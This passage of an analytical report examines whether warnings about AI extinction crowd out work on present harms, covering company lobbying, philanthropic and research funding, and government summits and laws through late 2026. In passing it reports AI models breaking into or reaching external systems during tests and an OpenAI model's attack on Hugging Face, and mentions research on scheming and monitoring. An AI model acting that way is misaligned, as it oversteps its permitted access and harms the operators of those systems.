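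Anthropic's record is mixed. It declined to support SB 1047 as written and asked for amendments, some of which weakened the bill's enforcement. A company that wanted strict regulation would not have asked for those. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic sent Newsom a letter saying that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only publicity. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it says that the company publicly opposed SB 1047. It adds that Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, a far weaker California law that took effect in 2026.

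Another version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Large AI companies might want expensive safety rules because small rivals couldn't afford to follow them. SB 1047 would have been a poor tool for this, since its cost threshold exempted most small developers, so a company's opposition to it doesn't refute the regulatory capture theory. Critics can't count that opposition as evidence for the theory either, because if they treat support for a safety law as capture and opposition as hypocrisy, no lobbying record could prove them wrong.

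Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of whom contradicted their own employers. The companies' opposition to the bill is a reason to discount what they say about their fears, but not what these supporters say.

### People who leave, and companies that pay

A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a discussion of Coxon's case by TechCrunch's editors. Anthony Ha said that Coxon differed from executives who warn of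 AI because resigning was a professional sacrifice. Kirsten Korosec suggested that investors may take danger as a sign of technical strength and value a company more highly for it. Sean O'Kane replied that incidents such as the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face didn't look like polished publicity.

These cases are strong evidence against the theory that the warnings are lies, because giving up money shows that someone believes a claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is true. They are weaker evidence against the theory that the industry attracts people who believe in its power. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible is unlikely to take a job building it, so even those who resign come from a group that was already inclined to believe in it.

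Anthropic's warnings haven't obviously won it lighter regulation, if that was their aim. The company told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, but said it expected to keep speaking out.

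Part of this is a lawyer's list of possible problems. The most serious dispute is real, though it isn't about extinction. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic evidently accepted a large loss to limit how people use its AI. That makes it harder to dismiss its principles as advertising, although a reputation for caution may also help it attract staff and some customers.

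### The same test for other warnings

Companies can also profit from drawing attention to present harms. When Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument in November 2023, Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, and rules against catastrophic misuse might have stopped it from doing so. Listeners therefore had the same reason to discount Clegg's word as an Anthropic executive's. But some present harms, such as false information on social media, arise on Meta's own platforms, so Clegg was partly directing regulators' attention to Meta itself. Meta's interest also doesn't make the harms less real, or ProPublica's figures on court software less accurate.

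Warnings about falling behind are at least as useful to business. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which benefit if politicians think that losing to China is the real danger and that safety rules would help China win. Anthropic makes a commercial version of this argument. According to Mowshowitz, it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, the development that many people worried about takeover fear most.

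Some critics have seen a commercial motive in calls to stop AI development. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objected that the 2023 pause letter was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give other companies, including some signatories' employers, time to catch up. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he founded xAI, an OpenAI competitor. Margaret Mitchell complained that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

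Critics have explained warnings both as a way to make OpenAI look powerful and as a way to hold it back. Either could be true of particular people. But almost any position on AI would benefit somebody, so pointing to a possible motive proves very little. It would be stronger evidence if someone's opinion had changed when their interests did. Musk was already warning about AI in 2015, before he had an AI company to promote, so xAI can't be the reason he first gave the warnings, though it may well be why he didn't follow the letter's advice.

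### Rivalry between the camps

One writer who worries about extinction has suggested that the distraction argument is really about status. On this theory, government action to prevent extinction implies that people like Yudkowsky were right and that critics like Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, were wrong. The public then trusts Yudkowsky's side more on everything else, and Gebru's side less. If Yudkowsky's side cares less about bias, work on bias suffers, even though the two risks aren't inherently in competition. The writer doesn't claim that anyone reasons this way consciously.

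The theory offers another explanation for Alexander's police example. The same people usually complain about both kinds of misconduct, so attention to one raises their standing on the other. The theory also fits the hostility in the AI debate, which disagreement about probabilities alone wouldn't explain.

The best reply to the charge of envy is that critics oppose the other camp because they think its beliefs are false and its actions harmful. If some environmentalists tried to block wind farms because they believed the turbines disturbed the Earth's spirit, a climate scientist would have good reason to argue against them, even though they drew attention to the environment. Likewise, Gebru may think that people who fear extinction have done more harm, for example by helping to start OpenAI, than good by making the public wary of AI. She could be mistaken, but she would be objecting to the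 consequences of their actions rather than to their status.

Critics' responses to the pause letter partly support this reply. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, whose research the letter cited, said they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces AI's harms to the people and corporations who deploy it, and asks for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. People concerned only with status would have been less likely to credit their rivals with good ideas. On the other side, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI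 Safety, said that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them.

The status theory is itself an argument from motive, so it has the same limits as the marketing charge. It may be a reason to trust critics less when they say that extinction talk is a distraction, but it can't show that they are wrong. It even describes a way they could be right. If a legislator takes advice from only a few experts, and picks those who fear extinction instead of those who study bias, then concern for one risk has reduced attention to the other, whatever anyone's motives.

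## How have these arguments affected research and its funding?

Foundations publish many of their grants, so anyone can check part of the crowding-out argument against their records. But the records only show what funders did. Whether work on extinction took money from work on bias depends on what the same funders would otherwise have done with that money.

### Where the money would otherwise have gone

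*When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (Alexander, 2021) argued that the money for extinction research did not come from a general AI fund that could easily be persuaded to switch to algorithmic bias, as critics of that research sometimes imply. It came from donors who cared about existential risk in particular, such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grant-maker. Neither had a reason to pay for work on present harms. If the fund gave up on AI, Alexander argued, it would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk might take up an unrelated engineering project.

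The same reasoning suggests that work on present harms competes mainly with other work on the same problems. A donor who wants to reduce unemployment might choose between helping people who lose jobs because of AI and helping people who lose them because of a disability. Alexander thought Acemoglu would probably have more success with donors like that.

Alexander inferred all this from donors' motives and gave no spending figures, but the record of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly fits his claim. It is the main philanthropic funder of AI safety research. The 2026 count *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found its former name in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers at three leading conferences, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Its other big causes include biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare. According to Coefficient Giving's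 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Pandemic prevention is therefore a likely alternative use for its AI money, as Alexander predicted, though nobody can observe what it would do if it lost interest in AI.

One partial exception is Coefficient Giving's June 2026 offer of $10 million to $30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the money is for research, policy and similar work on AI's risks and benefits, not for building new AI tools. So a funder best known in AI for its work on catastrophe will also pay for work on some nearer effects. The sum is at most about 3 percent of what it expects to spend on AI safety this year, and the call isn't specifically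 about bias.

Alexander's claim is much weaker where nobody has earmarked the money. A university department with one post to fill could hire someone who studies deceptive models or someone who studies discrimination. Public research councils, companies and graduates looking for a first job face similar choices.

### Grants before and after 2023

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to work on technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes two smaller funders: a training organisation that began making grants in 2026, and a fund that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

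AI ethics organisations receive far smaller sums, but the best-known ones kept their funders after the extinction warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* and *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*, both from 2021, give the terms of two early grants. In August 2023, less than three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Ford Foundation renewed its support for DAIR and gave the League its largest grant yet. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* and the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* show that both foundations funded DAIR again in 2025. The Ford Foundation also funded the League again that October. The December 2023 blog post that also studied search data is the source for the remaining grants in this table.

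| Grant | Approved | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to DAIR | October 2021 | $1.00 million | 30 months | $0.40 million |
| Ford to DAIR | August 2023 | $1.10 million | 24 months | $0.55 million |
| Ford to DAIR | April 2025 | $1.25 million | 21 months | $0.71 million |
| MacArthur to DAIR | 2021 | $1.00 million | 24 months | $0.50 million |
| MacArthur to DAIR | 2025 | $0.80 million | 22 months | $0.44 million |
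| Ford to the League | May 2021 | $0.57 million | 60 months | $0.11 million |
| Ford to the League | August 2023 | $1.33 million | 36 months | $0.44 million |
| Ford to the League | October 2025 | $0.71 million | 24 months | $0.36 million |
| MacArthur to the League | 2023 | $0.50 million | 24 months | $0.25 million |

The two foundations' combined support for DAIR rose from about $0.9 million a year under the 2021 grants to $1.15 million a year under the 2025 grants, not adjusted for inflation. Ford's latest grant to the League is smaller per year than the previous one, but the previous grant was probably still running when the new one started, so the League may have been receiving both.

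Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the August 2023 decisions may have come too early to show any effect of the warnings. The 2025 grants largely resolve this timing problem. A stronger objection is that the dispute may have made DAIR and the League more attractive to donors, because they are among the most prominent critics of extinction talk. A small group that audits welfare software and gets no press coverage might have fared worse. DAIR and the League might also have received more without the warnings.

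Foundations have also made much larger promises. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but gave no timeline for spending it. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* reports that in October 2025 a coalition of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years. Some of this money goes through a shared fund, and each foundation also makes its own grants. The shared fund's first round, announced in May 2026, came to just over $18 million. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, $8 million was for a first group of 12 organisations, including $500,000 for DAIR, and the rest was for an open call.

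The coalition describes its $500 million as new investment, but some of its members already funded this kind of work and would presumably have continued. Any money that is new to AI may have been diverted from other causes. The members include foundations that support the arts, education and workers' rights, so a grant to protect artists from AI might replace a grant to a theatre. That would be crowding out, but it would not reduce funding for work on either of the two AI risks.

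Present harms have almost certainly received a falling share of the philanthropic money for AI risks since 2024. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that in a single month, and its grant to Resolution alone is 128 times Ford's latest grant to DAIR. But according to Alexander, most of the extra safety money was never available for anything else. If that's right, most of the increase didn't take money away from work on present harms.

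### How funders explain themselves

None of these funders publicly explained its spending by ranking extinction against present harms. Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for its growth. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and it expects new donors to enter the field, so it wants organisations to be large enough to use those donors' money well. It also says it looks for the "most important and neglected problems" in AI and biological risk. This is a form of the priority argument, since the next dollar should do the most good on neglected problems, but Coefficient Giving doesn't name bias or fraud as a less important use of the money.

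Humanity AI's members mostly talk about who gets to make decisions about AI. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". Siegel Family Endowment, another member, says in *Who Controls AI?* that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in its future. Someone could hold that view and still fear extinction, which would affect every community.

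The coalition's grants don't clearly belong to one side either. Its priorities include security, though the examples it gives are driverless cars and automated lending decisions. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million for the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the industry, to expand its work on national security.

Press releases are a limited guide to foundations' motives, because a foundation has little to gain from publicly criticising another foundation's cause. Programme officers may well have compared the risks in private. But the public explanations don't show that displacement arguments influenced this funding, so anyone who claims they did would need evidence from any such private discussions.

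### Shared budgets

Philanthropy pays for a shrinking share of AI safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of the total in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The study also searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. It found links in five of the nine papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers it could search from 2026.

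The search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to explain a gap this large. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, including many whose universities or companies presumably pay for work on several subjects. If these researchers had not written about safety, they might have studied fairness or made models faster, but they would hardly have switched to preventing nuclear war. Alexander's answer about donors therefore has little bearing on most of the people now publishing on AI safety.

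But much of the work counted as safety in these figures has little to do with extinction specifically. A researcher who makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, for example, may never have thought about an AI takeover. The largest topics were interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Only 34 papers were about scheming and deception, and nine were about controlling AI systems that might resist.

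The most useful missing figure is the number of fairness papers in each year. Anyone could count them, because the same language model sorted papers into a class for ethics and fairness, and the data are public. The conferences accepted 6,619 papers in 2023 and 12,249 in 2025, so the number of fairness papers could have grown even if their share fell. If the number fell as safety research grew, that would be better evidence for crowding out than anything in the grant records, though it still wouldn't show what caused the fall.

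The most direct published claim of crowding out in research concerns companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published by five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that company research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, has declined. They attribute this to both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk.

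Those two causes are hard to separate because alignment research also improves products. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so a company might fund this research even if nobody there feared extinction. Published papers are also an imperfect record of what a company does. A team that corrects bias in a product may have no reason to write about it, or the company's lawyers may prefer that it not publish.

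The best-known cuts to AI ethics and safety teams suggest that commercial pressure matters more than competition between the two fields. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November, moving most of the members to generative AI. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". If fear of extinction had been taking staff from ethics, safety teams should have been secure. These are a few famous cases, though, and all three companies kept other people working on related problems.

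The US National Science Foundation has funded research on both fairness and safety in AI. In 2019 it began a programme on fairness with Amazon, and in 2023 it announced a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Outside money adds to a public budget, so it can pay for safety research without taking anything from fairness research. But if an agency has to contribute some of its own money to receive a donation, the donor can also influence how the agency spends that money. To show that this hurt fairness research, a critic would have to find a fairness project that the agency turned down as a result.

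Money for one field can also draw researchers away from another, even if no donor changes what they fund. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. Someone who can work out why a neural network gives a particular answer could use that skill to audit lending software or to look for deception in a new model, and many would choose the second job if it paid twice as much.

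So far, the recruits to AI safety that Coefficient Giving describes come mostly from outside research on present-day AI harms. It wants staff at the leading AI companies to start new safety organisations. It also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation about the project, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, led by the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman. These people would otherwise be building AI or proving theorems, and most were unlikely to study problems such as those with hiring software.

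### How separate are the two research communities?

If displacement arguments have divided researchers, collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers should be rare. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this using 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove those that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442 papers.

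A paper counted as "pure safety" if all its keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. Of the papers, 44.6 percent were pure safety, 45.9 percent were pure ethics, and only 9.5 percent were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. If purely safety and purely ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been around 50 percent.

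The combined literature on AI ethics and AI safety grew quickly. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 papers in 2020, 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. Their count of 1,275 for 2025 excludes two of the largest conferences. The biggest increase, 58 percent, came in 2024, the first full year after the extinction warnings. The two fields therefore weren't competing for a fixed number of papers, although the combined totals don't show whether ethics kept pace with safety.

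The labels behind these percentages are rough. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which are common in work on present harms. The instructions to the language model also gave a method for making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content as an example of safety research. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords wrongly picked out 41 percent of the papers that weren't about safety and 56 percent of those that weren't about ethics. The language model corrected these errors well, agreeing with each of two human checkers on more than 90 percent of a sample. But it only decided which papers to keep, and the keywords still determined each paper's camp.

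Authors also look much less divided than papers. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed, meaning they had worked on both sides, for example by writing one paper on robustness and another on gender bias. That is hard to reconcile with the 83.1 percent figure unless the calculation leaves out many of their collaborations.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5 percent of authors appeared on 88.1 percent of these chains (the paper's abstract says 5 percent of papers). When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, as it would in many sciences, and has little to do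 with a split between safety and ethics.

The evidence on distance is also mixed. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if labels were random, which suggests some separation. But the figure was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 percent, while for pairs of safety researchers it was 23.6 percent. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. AI ethics may be a collection of small groups that study different harms rather than a closed community.

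Shuffling the labels shows whether the separation is greater than chance would produce, but almost any two specialties would pass that test. Heart surgeons, for example, mostly write papers with each other, though they have no dispute with dermatologists. A fairer comparison would use two neighbouring subjects at the same conferences that have no public quarrel, such as fairness and privacy. If 83 percent of collaborations stayed within those subjects too, the gap between safety and ethics would need no special explanation.

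Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument helps explain the gap, as does the other side's complaint that ethics recommendations are often too vague for engineers to apply. They don't test either explanation, and different training, separate conferences and separate funders could have produced the same pattern. Their data could help narrow down the explanations, because they cover three years before the warnings of 2023 and more than two years after. If the distraction argument reduced collaboration between the camps, that collaboration should have fallen once the argument became common, and fallen most among the people who made it.

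## How have these arguments affected government agendas?

Governments are a better place than universities to look for one risk crowding out another. Summits and laws can cover only so much, so someone has to choose what to include, and officials sometimes explain in public why they left a risk out.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The organisers focused on two dangers, misuse and loss of control over advanced systems. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, denied that they were minimising misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. The organisers thought that existing international bodies and national governments could best deal with those risks, and mentioned work already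 under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended the focus on existential risk. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised, according to Computer Weekly.

The organisers proposed dividing up the work, with other bodies dealing with present harms. This is milder than a displacement argument, since they set those harms aside only for a two-day meeting. Their reason is good only if the other bodies do their share. Internationally, they did. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which Britain and the United States signed that September. The convention is legally binding on countries that ratify it, whereas the Bletchley summit's declaration has no legal force. The organisers' case was weaker within Britain,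 because the government's 2023 plan for AI asked existing regulators to apply principles such as fairness without giving them new powers.

Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) reports that more than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity" two days before it opened. In a letter to Sunak, quoted by UNI Global Union, they complained that it was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks while millions of people were already living with AI's harms. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, which helped to organise the letter, said AI was already influencing who gets hired and fired.

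The signatories also objected to the guest list. The organisers had room for about 100 people, and the signatories thought that a few large companies were shaping the rules while the workers and communities most affected had little say. This complaint doesn't depend on the first, since the organisers could have invited more trade unionists to discuss loss of control, or asked technology executives to discuss discrimination.

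Some critics also objected to the word "frontier", which the organisers used for the most capable general-purpose models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had called it a moving target that excludes existing models from "governance, regulation, and attention", as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports. This is a more precise account of crowding out than most, because rules written for frontier models would not cover a simple program that rejects job applicants, regardless of anyone's views on extinction.

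The discussions were broader than feared in the letter. Four of the first day's eight roundtables were about risks. Three covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered AI's effects on crime, elections and inequality. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the fourth concluded that existing frontier AI posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The loss-of-control group was more cautious. It agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody knew whether future ones could escape human oversight, though it thought a pause in some development might be suitable.

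On the second day, Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, warned ministers and executives about a different danger, the dominance of a handful of companies (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

Present harms got one of the four sessions on risk, which is some evidence that extinction had priority, but not that it took sessions away from discrimination. The summit probably would not have happened without the warnings of that spring, and world leaders would not have spent those two days discussing discrimination instead.

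### An American order on both kinds of risk

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, and directed federal agencies to act on discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who had warned that month about fears of extinction diverting legislators' attention, praised the order as comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights around the same time, but they passed very little.

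President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had accused it in their party platform of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The revocation ended both the companies' duty to report safety tests and the instructions on civil rights, so neither camp gained at the other's expense.

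Some protections survived in another form. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new rules for agencies' use of AI, which still required agencies to test systems that affect people's rights. In May, Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent.

### The House of Lords and the governor of California

In February 2024, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament, made the distraction argument in its report *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and warned ministers not to let them distract from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, child abuse images, disinformation and the use of copyrighted work to train models. It thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but not impossible, and wanted the government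 to prepare mandatory tests for high-risk models.

The committee also emphasised the risk that Britain might miss out on AI's economic benefits, and it thought the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow. Ministers could therefore follow its advice by doing more about present harms, by promoting the industry, or both. A year later, the government had published a plan to expand the industry and was about to drop bias as a subject of its AI institute's work.

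When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The dismissed risk here is catastrophe caused by very large models, and the favoured risks are those from small models and dangerous uses.

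The danger from small models is mainly a reason to add rules for them. It justifies having no rules for large ones only if the harm from SB 1047's false sense of security would have outweighed the bill's benefits, and Governor Newsom gave no evidence of that. He also worried about holding back innovation, and began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

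His later decisions suggest that leaving out small models wasn't his main objection. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It still has the gap he had complained about, since it applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, but it places a much lighter burden on companies.

Two weeks later Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. It requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is a machine if users might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of these chatbots and another that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers, calling both too broad. For both catastrophic risk and present harms,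 he signed a mild bill and rejected a stronger one. If he had thought one kind of risk was a distraction from the other, he would have treated them differently.

### From safety to opportunity

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park took place in Paris in February 2025, and its French hosts called it the AI Action Summit. They devoted much more of the agenda to jobs, culture and public services than the British had. Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

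Vance dismissed a much wider range of risks than the Lords committee had. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and made no exception for rules about present harms. He did promise that American AI would be good for workers and free of ideological bias, meaning the political slant that Sacks later complained about. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

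The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. One of Britain's objections was that it did too little about national security.

By the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the change of emphasis had spread beyond Washington. The American delegation promoted exports and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration stressed security, innovation and voluntary, industry-led measures. MeriTalk contrasts this with the Bletchley declaration, which focused on safety and fair access.

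### Bias leaves the British institute's remit

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, to the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

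Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start. That is only partly right, because when ministers introduced the institute in November 2023, their list of planned tests included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute may never have done much of that work, but the subject was removed from its remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told reporters he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute saw the institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI.

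The government removed unfairness from its agenda but kept fraud and child abuse images, which are also present harms, and research on loss of control. So it didn't divide present harms from future ones. Weapons, cyberattacks and fraud all involve someone who means to do harm, whereas a hiring program can discriminate without anyone intending it to. A security agency is used to looking for enemies, so it can easily set aside harms that don't involve one.

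Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune noted that this closely resembled Vance's message two days earlier. The decision therefore had an economic motive as well as a security one, and people outside the government cannot easily tell which mattered more.

### What governments proposed in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into or reached external systems during tests. Coxon's resignation letter followed in September. Politicians who had spoken mostly of opportunity began to talk about control again.

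On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of checks: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

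Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already in use might meet that definition, so the bill isn't only about the future. Cappelletti (2026) points out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress.

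British Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions about AI's dangers in the House of Commons in September, after Hubinger's warning. When an opposition leader raised a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the country's AI institute, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He went much further on 30 November, saying in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI that improves itself without human control was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

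The table compares these three proposals with an earlier bill, which Sanders announced in March 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

| Proposal | Catastrophic risks | Present harms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act, March | AI that threatens humanity's future | Lost jobs, privacy, civil rights, electricity prices, the environment | Bill in Congress |
| Superintelligence ban, September | Superintelligence, AI that could overthrow a government | Unauthorised cyberattacks by AI | Bill in Congress |
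| White House accord, September | Misaligned models, biological and chemical threats | Hacking, including by the models themselves | Signed, voluntary |
| Manchester Compact, November | Loss of human control | Misuse by "bad actors", with no examples | Proposal |

The superintelligence ban and the Manchester Compact contain no specific terms on bias, lost jobs or surveillance, and Mascellino reports none in the accord. Burnham dealt with one present harm separately. He announced a review of all departments' defences after hackers recently attacked the government department that pays benefits, apparently with AI's help. His government had also budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

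Many communities oppose new data centres because of their effect on electricity bills. On the day Trump signed the accord, a reporter asked whether his support for data centres would lose Republicans votes. Trump replied that technology companies would work to make communities "happy" about the construction, and later told reporters that the companies would make "massive contributions" to them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He set aside a complaint about a present harm in favour of building more data centres, without appealing to extinction risk.

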